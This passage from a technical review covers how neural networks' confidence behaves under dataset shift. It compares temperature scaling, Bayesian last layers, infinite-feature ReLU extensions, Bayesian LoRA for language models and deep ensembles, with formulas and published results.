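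Roschewitz and colleagues used the same settings for every task and chose them by calibration on unshifted data. They did not tune the method to the shifts, which an engineer could not do in practice.

*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* gives a less favourable account of label smoothing. In its experiments, smoothing simply lowered confidence. This would help on shifted data, where confidence is too high, but could make networks underconfident on familiar data. Roschewitz and colleagues' results fit this account. The combined loss often raised the ECE on familiar data, and once the researchers corrected confidence after training, no loss was consistently better than cross-entropy.

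A small change to temperature scaling was more effective for single networks. Unlabelled pictures of textures were added to the calibration set, about one for every ten ordinary pictures, each with a target of equal probability for every class. The temperature was then fitted to the combined set. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including those involving mammograms and wildlife, which are unrelated to the textures.

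In the example with two classes, suppose the network's lead on the textures is 3. Adding one texture for every ten familiar inputs raises the best temperature from 1.82 to 2.04. Confidence on the shifted data falls from 83.9% to 81.3%, a little closer to the accuracy of 60%. But confidence on familiar data also falls, from 90% to 87.7%, which makes the network slightly underconfident on that data. Roschewitz and colleagues saw the same trade-off in real networks. On several tasks, calibrating with textures lowered the ECE under shift but raised it on familiar data, sometimes substantially.

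Ensembles of three networks, chosen at random from those trained, were better calibrated under shift than their members were on average, with or without a correction. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results. However, ensembles need a different correction from single networks. Adding textures to the calibration set often worsened an ensemble's calibration under shift, and even more on familiar data. Averaging already lowers confidence when the members disagree, so a higher temperature may lower it too far.

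Fitting a temperature to each network before averaging their predictions gave better calibration under shift, while fitting one temperature to the average gave better calibration on familiar data. This is probably because an average of calibrated networks is often slightly underconfident on familiar data. A temperature fitted to the average corrects this by raising confidence, but it also raises confidence on shifted data, where the lower confidence was useful.

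### Vision-language models

Vision-language models take pictures and text as input. Some can classify a picture "zero-shot", by comparing it with written class names instead of learning from labelled examples. *M-PFT* (2026) measured these models' calibration on the four kinds of pictures that Zou and colleagues used: new photographs, sketches, artistic renditions and photographs chosen because a ResNet misclassified them. The average ECE was 3.92% for zero-shot classification and 2.03% with a new method of tuning the model's prompts.

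The uncorrected 152-layer ResNet averaged about 26% on the four collections, or 17% without the photographs chosen to make a ResNet fail. The two studies selected classes differently, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but the difference is large. Newer models can be well calibrated, at least on these natural shifts.

Calibration is much worse when the input is damaged or contradictory. *MedQ-Deg* (2026) degraded medical images in steps and found that every model tested became more overconfident as its performance fell. The weaker models were the most overconfident when the degradation was severe.

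In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested ten models that process video, sound and text together. In the original examples, all three are about the same thing, such as a barking dog. The researchers replaced one, two or all three with material about something else and asked a multiple-choice question with an option to abstain. When they replaced all three, human annotators judged abstaining correct in about 98% of cases.

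Gemini 2.5, a Google model from 2025, dropped from 96.5% to 70.5% accuracy under these changes, counting abstention as correct where the annotators chose it. The average probability of the token for its chosen answer fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%, so the gap between probability and accuracy grew from 3 to 28 points. Prompting the models to reason step by step made them more accurate on the original examples but also more overconfident. Al Nazi and colleagues created conflicts that are unusual in ordinary recordings, so their figures can't be used to predict how overconfident a model would be under a natural shift.

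### What these measurements can show

The ECE values in these comparisons depend partly on how the analyst groups the predictions. Suppose a network gives half its answers 70% confidence and the other half 90%, and is right on 80% of each. The ECE is 10 points if the two halves are in separate groups, but zero if they are in one group, because average confidence then equals accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* found that changing the number of groups can reverse which of two models appears better calibrated.

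Small groups can make a well-calibrated network look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated network gives ten answers at 80% confidence, it will often get seven or nine right by chance instead of eight. The average gap between confidence and accuracy from chance alone is almost 10 percentage points, and with 50 answers in a group it is still about 4.5. One of the mammography scanners that Roschewitz and colleagues tested supplied only 498 images, whereas the largest shifted set had more than 108,000. Part of a high ECE on a small set may be noise.

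Many researchers also report the Brier score, which doesn't require grouping predictions. For each input, it adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the correct ones, which are 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. But the score also improves when accuracy does, so the large improvement that Roschewitz and colleagues found for foundation models reflects higher accuracy as well as better calibration.

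Researchers can control the strength of artificial distortions, but a method that works on them may have no advantage on real shifts. Energy-based calibration, a more elaborate relative of temperature scaling that also uses texture pictures, had given the best results on distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet pictures. On the eight tasks with real shifts, Roschewitz and colleagues found that ordinary temperature scaling did at least as well when it used the same textures. Most of the benefit seems to come from the textures rather than the more elaborate calculation.

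Good calibration under moderate shift also doesn't guarantee low confidence on inputs that belong to none of the classes. When Ovadia and colleagues gave their CIFAR-10 networks pictures of house numbers, temperature scaling spread the probabilities more widely than any other method, although it had been worse than the ensemble on badly distorted pictures. But when they trained a network to sort messages from ten newsgroups and tested it on messages from ten others, temperature scaling barely increased its uncertainty, and only ensembles were consistently less certain about the new messages.

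Even the strongest distortions in these tests keep pixel values within their normal range. The theorem of Hein and colleagues concerns inputs that grow without limit, so a low ECE on all 80 distorted test sets is not evidence against it.

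## How far does a Bayesian last layer fix the problem?

A Bayesian last layer can keep a ReLU network's confidence below 100% however much we scale up the input, but the limit may be so close to 100% that it makes no practical difference. The method keeps the features the network has learned and replaces the fixed weights of the last layer with a probability distribution over those weights. The network then averages its predictions over that distribution, which is a version of the averaging MacKay recommended that takes little computation. A later extension lowers the limit to the confidence the network would have if it gave every class the same probability.

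### Averaging over the last layer

With two classes, a network needs only one logit a, the lead of one class over the other. The logistic function, which is softmax for two classes, turns it into a probability:

σ(a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a)), where a = w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of features and w the list of last-layer weights. Suppose that w follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how uncertain the weights are and how their uncertainties are related. The logit is then Gaussian too, with mean m and variance v:

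m = μ · φ, v = φᵀ Σ φ

With a single feature, v is the variance of the weight times the square of the feature.

The network's probability is the average of σ(a) over this distribution. It has no exact formula, but Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, use a good approximation that goes back to MacKay. The logistic curve is close to Φ(√(π/8) a), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian number Z is below t. The average of this curve is the probability that Z is below √(π/8) a when both Z and a are random. The difference Z − √(π/8) a is Gaussian, with mean −√(π/8) m and variance 1 + πv/8, so the average is Φ(√(π/8) m / √(1 + πv/8)). Turning Φ back into the logistic curve gives a probability of σ(z), where z is a softened logit:

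z = m / √(1 + πv/8)

The denominator works like a temperature that depends on the input. It is 1 when there is no uncertainty in the weights and grows as the logit becomes more uncertain. Since it is always positive, z has the same sign as m, so a two-class network predicts the same classes as before. With more classes, researchers usually sample weights and average the softmax probabilities, which can change a few predictions.

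### The Laplace approximation

The exact distribution over the weights after seeing the data, the posterior, is hard to compute. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian in four steps:

1. Choose a prior, the distribution of the weights before seeing the data. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ₀², which has the same effect on training as weight decay.
2. Train the network as usual. The trained weights are a peak of the posterior and become the mean μ.
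3. Measure how sharply the logarithm of the posterior curves downwards at the peak. The curvature is high in a direction where a small change to the weights would make the fit much worse.
4. Invert the matrix of curvatures to get the covariance Σ. High curvature gives low variance.

For a two-class last layer with one feature, the result is

1 / variance = 1/σ₀² + Σᵢ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ) φᵢ²

where the sum runs over the training examples and pᵢ is the network's probability for one of the classes. Take a prior variance of 1 and 100 examples with a feature value of 1. If the network gives each a probability of 90%, the right side is 1 + 9 = 10 and the variance is 0.1. If it gives each 99%, the right side is 1.99 and the variance is 0.5, because examples that the network is nearly certain about add little curvature. If the feature is zero in every training example, the variance stays at the prior value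 of 1.

The method works on a network that is already trained. For an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, Kristiadi and colleagues needed 23 seconds to fit the Gaussian. Classifying the test images took 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. Two versions that treated the weights in every layer as uncertain took 100 and 151 seconds.

### Why confidence levels off below 100%

When we scale an input by a large factor α, it ends up in an outer linear region, where the features grow linearly with α. The mean logit m then also grows linearly with α. The variance v grows with α², so the standard deviation grows in proportion to α. For large α, the 1 in the denominator of z becomes negligible, and the numerator and denominator grow at the same rate, so z and the confidence each approach a constant.

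The table shows this for a single feature whose weight has a mean of 2:

| Feature value | Ordinary network | Weight variance 1 | Weight variance 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 84.5% | 87.9% |
| 2 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 95.4% | 99.98% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 96.0% | 99.99996% |
| Limit | 100% | 96.1% | 99.99999% |

Confidence levels off at about 96% when the variance is 1, but when the variance is 0.04 it levels off so close to 100% that no user could tell the difference.

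As the feature grows, a positive weight leads to certainty in one class and a negative weight to certainty in the other. The exact predicted probability of the first class, averaged over the possible weights, therefore approaches the probability that the weight is positive. For a mean of 2 and a variance of 1, that is 97.7%, slightly above the 96.1% from the approximate formula. If the variance is 0.04 instead, the mean is ten standard deviations above zero, so the weight is almost certainly positive.

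Kristiadi and colleagues prove the general result for two-class ReLU networks. Using the softened logit, confidence in the limit is at most

σ( ‖μ‖ / √(π λ / 8) )

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ is the smallest variance that the Gaussian has in any direction. This ceiling is below 1 whenever λ is above zero, but nothing in the theorem makes it low. More training data usually shrink the variances, which raises the ceiling.

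### What happened to real networks

Kristiadi and colleagues tested the method on images of random noise, multiplying the pixel values by 2,000. The table gives average confidence. "All layers" is the more elaborate of the two methods that treat every layer's weights as uncertain.

| Training set | Scaled noise: ordinary | Scaled noise: Bayesian last layer | Scaled noise: all layers | Own test images: ordinary | Own test images: Bayesian last layer |
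|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% | 99.2% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% | 97.1% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% | 98.5% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% | 81.2% | 74.6% |

On three of the four datasets, the last-layer method lowered confidence on scaled noise from near-certain to fairly low, even though the theorem covers only two classes. It plainly failed on MNIST, although the paper describes all the Bayesian methods as performing well on scaled noise. Such a failure would be expected if the ceiling on the method's confidence were very close to 100%. Temperature scaling left confidence on the noise at 98.4% or higher on all four datasets.

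Part of the success on the other datasets came from tuning. The researchers chose the prior variance to give accurate probabilities on held-out pictures and low confidence on noise images. The test images were scaled-up noise of the same kind, so the results may not carry over to other distant inputs.

In another experiment, where each network distinguished two similar classes, the Bayesian last layer also lowered confidence on ordinary data. The MNIST network's confidence fell from 100% to 67.5% on noise scaled by 100, but also from 99.9% to 79.4% on ordinary test digits. If the network was right about nearly all the digits, as such networks usually are, the change left it underconfident by almost 20 points.

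The benefit was modest on unfamiliar pictures of ordinary brightness. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers fell from 62.5% to 45.9%, still well above the 10% it would have if it spread its confidence evenly across the ten classes. The network gave a randomly chosen familiar picture higher confidence than a house number 96.4% of the time, up from 95.8% for the ordinary network. The method had mostly lowered confidence on both kinds of picture. Ovadia and colleagues had similarly found that two other last-layer methods hardly improved calibration on badly distorted CIFAR-10 pictures.

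### Making the variance grow faster

Confidence approaches a fixed value because the standard deviation of the logit grows only as fast as its mean. For the classes to become equally probable, the standard deviation must grow faster than the mean. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2021) achieves this by adding infinitely many ReLU units to a trained network.

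Suppose that an input has a single number x, and that the extra units switch on at evenly spaced points c from zero outwards. A unit outputs zero up to its own point c and x − c beyond it. If its weight is random with mean zero, it adds nothing to the mean logit, but it adds a variance proportional to (x − c)². The total over all units is proportional to

∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³ / 3

The variance grows with the cube of distance because more units are active at greater distances and each one contributes more. The method scales the weights so that the total stays finite. For inputs with many dimensions, it averages this variance over the dimensions and adds mirrored units for negative values.

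The mean logit still grows in proportion to α, while the standard deviation now grows with √(α³). The softened logit therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√α, and a two-class network's confidence approaches 50%. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that with C classes every probability approaches 1/C, whatever the Gaussian distribution over the original weights. The extra units need no training, because only their combined variance enters the calculation. That variance is negligible near zero, so the method centres the training data there.

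The decline can be slow. Suppose we take the example with a weight variance of 0.04 and add a variance of 0.01 times the cube of the feature. Confidence rises to 99.96% at a feature value of 10, then falls to 99.8% at 20, 95.8% at 100 and 73% at 1,000. Adding more variance makes the decline start at smaller feature values, but also lowers confidence nearer the training data.

In the experiments, confidence fell at moderate distances from the training data. Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied test images by factors of up to 100. With only a Bayesian last layer, confidence on the MNIST images stayed far above 10%, the value for an even spread over the ten digits. Adding the extension made predictions approach an even spread across classes on all four datasets.

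Distance in pixel values is a poor guide to whether a picture of normal brightness is unfamiliar, so the researchers also added extra variance based on the features in the hidden layers. The table shows how many unfamiliar pictures the networks wrongly accepted, averaged over five collections, when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. The last two columns differ in how the researchers chose the amount of extra variance.

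| Training set | Ordinary network | Bayesian last layer | Extension, tuned on familiar pictures | Extension, also tuned on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| SVHN | 17.8% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

The gain was very large on MNIST but small on CIFAR-100, where the best version still accepted 63% of unfamiliar pictures. A proof about the limit is therefore a poor guide to how well the method works on realistic inputs. Tuning on noise also slightly worsened calibration on familiar data. Tuning on real photographs, which are closer to the training data than noise is, improved detection of unfamiliar pictures but worsened calibration further.

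### How uncertain should the prior be?

In these experiments, researchers adjust the prior's variance until the network's confidence looks right, although a prior is meant to describe which weights are plausible before anyone sees the data. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that raising the prior variance lowers confidence for every input. At zero variance, the method gives the ordinary network's predictions. Very high values make the network underconfident on familiar data. Choosing the value that best fits held-out familiar data avoids this, but such data contain no information about how uncertain the network should be far from its training data.

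The prior also has limited power where the data are informative. In the formula for a single feature, if the training examples contribute a curvature of 10, the variance can't exceed 0.1, however wide the prior. With a mean weight of 2, confidence then levels off at 99.996% or higher. In a network with hundreds of features, the prior mostly controls the directions that the training data don't constrain, so its effect depends on whether a strange input activates those directions. This could explain why confidence on scaled noise was low for the CIFAR-10 network but not for the MNIST one, although the researchers did not test it.

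In the thesis *Foundations of Reliable Inference*, Huang (2026) calls Bayesian learning a "best-effort" method because it improves reliability in experiments but does not guarantee it. Huang also treats good calibration on familiar data and low confidence on unfamiliar data as conflicting aims, which matches the trade-off in both papers by Kristiadi and colleagues.

### When averaging reduces accuracy

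Even if making one layer Bayesian helps, a fully Bayesian network can do much worse than an ordinary one on inputs unlike its training data, as Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally demanding method that samples weights from something close to the exact posterior. On ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, a 20-layer ResNet that averaged over these samples was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinarily trained one. On heavily pixelated pictures, it was right only 44% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary network.

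The cause is easiest to see in MNIST, where the corner pixels are always black. Their value is zero, so the weights attached to them have no effect on any training example, and the posterior for these weights is the same as the prior. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes such weights towards zero, while a Bayesian network samples them at random from the prior. If noise then brightens the corners, these random weights pass meaningless signals to the rest of the network. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any combination of inputs that is constant in the training data.

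They propose a prior with low variance in those directions. For a convolutional network on noisy digits, this prior raised the accuracy of the Bayesian average from 32.7% to 58.3%. The fix is only partial, because on some other corruptions the Bayesian average remained less accurate than an ordinarily trained network.

A Bayesian last layer largely avoids this problem because its features are fixed and its logits are linear in the uncertain weights. Izmailov and colleagues show that in Bayesian linear regression, averaging over the weights gives the same mean prediction as ordinary training. If a feature was always zero in training and its weight has a prior mean of zero, that weight adds only uncertainty. Suppose that a noisy image has a mean logit of 4 and activates such a feature with a value of 3. If the feature's weight has a variance of 1, it adds 9 to the variance of the logit. Confidence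 falls from 98.2% to 86.7%, but the predicted class stays the same.

### Does Bayesian reasoning call for doubt far from the data?

In *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, D'Angelo and Henning (2021) question whether a Bayesian network should be expected to be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a model that allows only two functions, which give different outputs everywhere. A few observations in a small region can establish which function is correct, and the model is then certain about every input, including those far from the observations. Bayesian uncertainty measures how much the functions that still fit the data disagree, and this disagreement need not grow with distance from the data.

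Whether they disagree depends on the prior and the network's design. D'Angelo and Henning studied idealized, infinitely wide networks, for which they could compute the Bayesian average exactly. Some designs were uncertain wherever there were no data, but ReLU networks were not reliably so. In one test, they trained ReLU models to distinguish pairs of digits, using 1,000 examples for each pair. The models were less uncertain about some pictures of clothing than about some test digits. Poor approximation could not have caused this, because the calculation was exact.

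They also argue that good predictions can require confidence far from the training data. On data from a periodic function, a model whose prior assumed periodicity had about half the test error of one that assumed only smoothness. The periodic model was also confident far beyond the data, where the smooth model was uncertain. If the pattern continues there, that confidence is justified, as it is for the network that sorts parcels by weight.

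By this argument, the ceiling on a Bayesian last layer's confidence depends on the assumption that the logit continues in a straight line. With a mean weight of 2 and a variance of 0.04, near-certainty far from the data is correct if that assumption holds, but the assumption is doubtful. The extra ReLU units in the 2021 method replace it with the assumption that the function may bend again anywhere beyond the data, which leads to low confidence there.

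Bayesian methods can still detect unfamiliar inputs well, particularly when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, trained networks on at most 5,000 images from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and found that Bayesian detection scores beat the corresponding scores from ordinary networks. With few examples, many different weights fit the data, so there is more disagreement between predictions to measure. Better detection does not guarantee better accuracy, however. Izmailov and colleagues found that full Bayesian averaging can be less accurate than ordinary training on very small datasets.

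### Bayesian methods for fine-tuned language models

A standard transformer's final normalization already caps its confidence below 100%. According to *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), pretrained language models are reasonably well calibrated, but fine-tuning them for a specific task often makes them overconfident. Researchers apply Bayesian methods to language models to correct this overconfidence rather than to impose a ceiling.

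Engineers often fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and adds the product of two much smaller matrices to some of the weight matrices. Laplace-LoRA applies the Laplace approximation to these small matrices after fine-tuning. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) explains that the method treats the logits as approximately linear in the added weights, so the logits again have a Gaussian distribution that it can sample from. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the curvature takes a lot of memory and that each prediction requires a backward pass through the model to compute how the logits respond to the weights.

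A variational Bayesian last layer needs only one forward pass through the main network per prediction. It learns the features and the Gaussian together, rather than fitting the Gaussian after training. Training rewards a good average fit to the data and penalizes a Gaussian that moves far from the prior. *probly* (2026) describes the result as essentially Bayesian logistic regression on learned features.

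Xiang, Li and Lu (2026), in *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters*, combined the two approaches. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, on multiple-choice science questions, using a variational last layer. They then recomputed the covariance of that layer with the Laplace approximation. Confidence here is the probability that the model gives its chosen answer out of the listed options. The table shows the ECE on similar questions, on a different set of school science questions, and on college-level chemistry:

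| Method | Similar questions | Other school science | College chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 8.3% | 10.3% | 28.7% |
| Laplace-LoRA | 7.4% | 5.1% | 11.7% |
| Variational last layer | 3.0% | 4.1% | 15.1% |
| Variational last layer, then Laplace | 2.3% | 3.9% | 10.3% |

The combined method removed almost two thirds of the calibration error on chemistry, and its accuracy was about 49%, compared with 48% for ordinary fine-tuning. It was also roughly ten times as fast as methods that need several passes through the whole model. But on chemistry, it beat Laplace-LoRA by about as much as results vary between training runs, and the variational layer without the final Laplace step did worse than Laplace-LoRA.

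Some Bayesian methods barely helped under the larger shift. In the same tests, C-LoRA, which adjusts its uncertainty to each input, had an ECE of 28.0% on chemistry, almost as high as that of ordinary fine-tuning. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports a similar 26.5% for C-LoRA. *Toward Ethical AI Through Bayesian Uncertainty in Neural Question Answering* (2025) found that a Laplace approximation for the output layer of BERT, a much smaller model, improved calibration only modestly. The ordinary model was already fairly well calibrated, so there was less to correct.

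Xiang and colleagues also note that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features, no distribution over the last layer's weights can separate them. They found that the weight changes learned by ordinary LoRA collapse almost into a single direction, so they used a variant that keeps several directions distinct. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) adds that a variational last layer can't represent uncertainty about the nonlinear layers before it and therefore estimates uncertainty poorly where data are sparse.

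The choice of prior matters as much for language models as for image networks. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) estimate the prior's variance before fine-tuning begins. Their method compares the pretrained model's errors on pairs of fine-tuning examples. If examples that respond alike to a change in the weights also tend to have errors in the same direction, fine-tuning will probably need to change the weights substantially, so the prior should be wide. On RoBERTa-large, an older language model, the method gave better calibration than ordinary fine-tuning or the standard Bayesian way of choosing the prior, and it needed no held-out data. It was competitive with the alternatives at detecting unfamiliar inputs, but not clearly better.

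## When does averaging several networks lower false confidence?

Averaging the predictions of several networks lowers false confidence when the networks predict different classes. If they all predict the same wrong class, the average is as confident as they are. Far from the training data, each ReLU network approaches certainty, so the average probability of a class is close to the fraction of networks that predict it. Ordinary training does nothing to make the networks predict different classes there.

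### Training and averaging

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed a simple alternative to Bayesian networks. An engineer trains M networks of the same design on the same data. Each network starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different random order. The deep ensemble then averages their probabilities for each class k:

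p̄ₖ(x) = (1/M) Σₘ pₖ⁽ᵐ⁾(x)

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend five networks. On ImageNet, five lowered the error rate from 22.2% to 19.1%, and ten lowered it only a little further, to 18.7%. They also tried training each network on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. This should make the networks more varied, but performance got worse.

If every member chooses the same class, the ensemble's confidence is the average of theirs. For example, if two networks assign "cat" probabilities of 99% and 95%, the ensemble assigns it 97%. The ensemble's confidence falls below the members' average only when the members choose different classes.

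Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained ensembles on handwritten digits and tested them on letters. Larger ensembles were rightly less certain about the letters. But averaging cannot correct a mistake that all the members make, and the members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

### Members' own uncertainty and their disagreement

An ensemble can be uncertain because its members are uncertain or because they contradict one another. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, separate the two with a simple measure of uncertainty, U(p) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ². It is zero for a certain prediction and grows as the probability spreads out. For any ensemble,

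U(p̄) = average of the members' U + disagreement

where disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, added up over the classes. With two members and two classes:

| Members' probabilities for the first class | Ensemble's probability | Total uncertainty | Members' average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
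| 100% and 0% | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100% and 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many researchers use entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, in place of U, and the same split holds. They often treat the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. This reading is risky because disagreement is zero whenever the members give the same answer, even if none of them has any basis for it, as in the last row.

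### Far from the data, the average becomes a vote

Hein and colleagues' theorem applies separately to each network in a ReLU ensemble. The following argument derives from that theorem, not from experiments.

Scale an input x by a growing factor α. For almost every x, each member's probability for some class tends to 1, and its other probabilities tend to 0. Different members may favour different classes. The directions in which the theorem fails for at least one of five members still take up no volume. The ensemble's probability for class k therefore tends to the share of members that end up choosing k:

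p̄ₖ(αx) → (number of members that choose k) / M

If five members split three to two between two classes, the ensemble's confidence tends to 60%. If all five agree, it tends to 100%, as it does for a single network. The lowest possible limit is 20%, when all five choose different classes, so with ten classes the ensemble can never reach an even spread of 10% each.

A Bayesian last layer's confidence also levels off, at a value set by the layer's distribution over weights. An ensemble uses a count of a few trained networks instead of that distribution.

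Disagreement among the networks limits confidence far from the training data when their probabilities are averaged. Some engineers average logits instead, but the average of several ReLU networks' logits is itself the output of one larger ReLU network, so confidence again tends to 1. Suppose three of five networks give the first class a logit lead of 2α and the other two give it a lead of −α. The average lead is 0.8α, which grows without limit as α increases, even though two networks disagree.

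Ordinary training does not push the members to disagree far from the training data, because the loss depends only on their predictions for the training examples, which are the same for every member. If five members chose between two classes at random, they would all agree one time in 16. Real members share a design and a dataset, so they will often extend the same trend beyond the data and agree much more often than that.

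When members do disagree, the size of the disagreement may depend on their starting weights. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) analyses directions that the training data leave unconstrained in a linear model. Gradient descent never changes the weights in those directions, so the members keep their random starting values. Doubling the typical size of the starting weights quadruples the variance between predictions, even though the data and what the model can learn from them stay the same.

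### When a single feature grows

Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, prove a related result for inputs in which one feature grows while the others stay fixed, as when one measurement in a patient's record becomes extreme. They assume that every class's logit has a nonzero slope in every feature in the linear region where each network ends up. Four measures of uncertainty then settle at fixed values: the highest probability, the variance between members, the entropy of the average, and the disagreement based on entropy. The theorem applies to ensembles and to variational methods, which sample several networks from a fitted distribution over weights.

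A fixed level of uncertainty may still be high enough. With two classes, settling at a probability of 50% for each class would be ideal. Ulmer and Cinà note that the relation between the final level and the members' diversity still needs study.

The vote argument gives the level, but unlike the theorem, it also assumes that no two classes within a member tie for the steepest slope in the growing feature. Ulmer and Cinà also rule out equal slopes when they prove that a single network becomes certain of one class. Suppose a member's logits are 2t + 1, 2t and t, where t is the growing feature. None of the slopes is zero, but the first two logits rise at the same rate, so the member's probabilities settle at 73%, 27% and 0%. The ensemble's average still settles, but this member no longer contributes a whole vote to one class.

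When there are no such ties and five networks split three to two, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.67 nats, all of it due to disagreement between the networks. If all five predict the same class, the highest probability is 1 and every other measure is zero, so no threshold on these scores could flag the input.

Ulmer and Cinà also trained networks on two interlocking crescents of points. Ordinary ensembles had large regions of constant uncertainty that stretched away from the data. These regions were less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged the members to differ.

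### Can one larger network do the same?

Abe and colleagues question whether disagreement is what makes ensembles useful on shifted data. They tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. As expected, members disagreed more about shifted pictures than familiar ones. But among pictures with the same average member uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same for both kinds, so it added little information about whether a picture was shifted.

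They then compared an ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newly collected test set with the same classes. Their improvements over a single small ResNet also came on much the same pictures, with a correlation of 0.81 on the original test set and 0.76 on the new one.

Ovadia and colleagues had found that doubling a network's filters did not improve its calibration under strong shift. This is compatible with Abe and colleagues' findings, because they compared models with matching performance, which adding weights alone may not achieve. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training a single network to match an ensemble can be difficult.

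*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) analyzes models that predict a number from random features, which are the outputs of a first layer whose random weights stay fixed. Training sets only the last layer. The paper proves that when each model has more features than training examples, the average of infinitely many models equals one model with infinitely many features. The variance between members is therefore the expected squared difference between a member's prediction and that of the infinitely wide model. It measures how much the prediction would change with more width, which can differ from how much it would change with more data.

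The equivalence between an ensemble and one larger network cannot hold for classifiers at every distance from the training data. Far enough away, the confidence of one larger ReLU network still approaches 100%, while the average confidence of five networks that split three to two approaches 60%. Abe and colleagues tested photographs that differed only moderately from the training data, where each member's confidence is not yet close to 100%.

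### Averaging calibrated networks

Averaging usually makes predictions less confident, which improves calibration only if the members were overconfident. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, demonstrated this with ResNets trained on CIFAR-100. Single networks were right 70.8% of the time and the ensemble 78.4%. The table shows the ECE:

| Method | Single networks | Ensemble |
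|---|---|---|
| No temperature scaling | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Scale each network, then average | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| Average, then scale once | – | 3.4% |

Scaling the networks before averaging them made each one well calibrated but left the ensemble badly underconfident, because averaging raises accuracy while lowering confidence. Suppose three networks choose between two classes, each with 80% confidence and 80% accuracy, and make independent errors. The majority is right 89.6% of the time. The ensemble's confidence is 80% when all three agree and 60% when they don't, for an average of 70.4%. Real networks share many errors, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is usually smaller.

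For two classes, Rahaman and Thiery prove that averaging calibrated networks always produces a miscalibrated ensemble unless the networks' predictions are identical. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also concludes that engineers must calibrate the ensemble itself. A review, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), calls ensembles the de facto gold standard but adds that their advantage narrows once the individual networks are calibrated.

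Roschewitz and colleagues found that correcting the average has a drawback under dataset shift. Rahaman and Thiery found that the best temperature for an ensemble was consistently below 1, which raises confidence. A temperature of 0.5, for example, would turn a 60–40 prediction between two classes into 69–31.

Rahaman and Thiery also trained 30 networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and sorted the test pictures by their distance from the training set, measured using features from a separate network. The ensemble's confidence fell with distance, but its accuracy fell faster.

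### Disagreement in larger models

If larger networks agree more, their disagreement becomes a weaker sign that an input is unfamiliar. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and averaged the predictions within each group. With larger groups, the averages disagreed less about pictures of house numbers, because they all approached the same overall prediction. Disagreement also became slightly worse at separating house numbers from familiar pictures.

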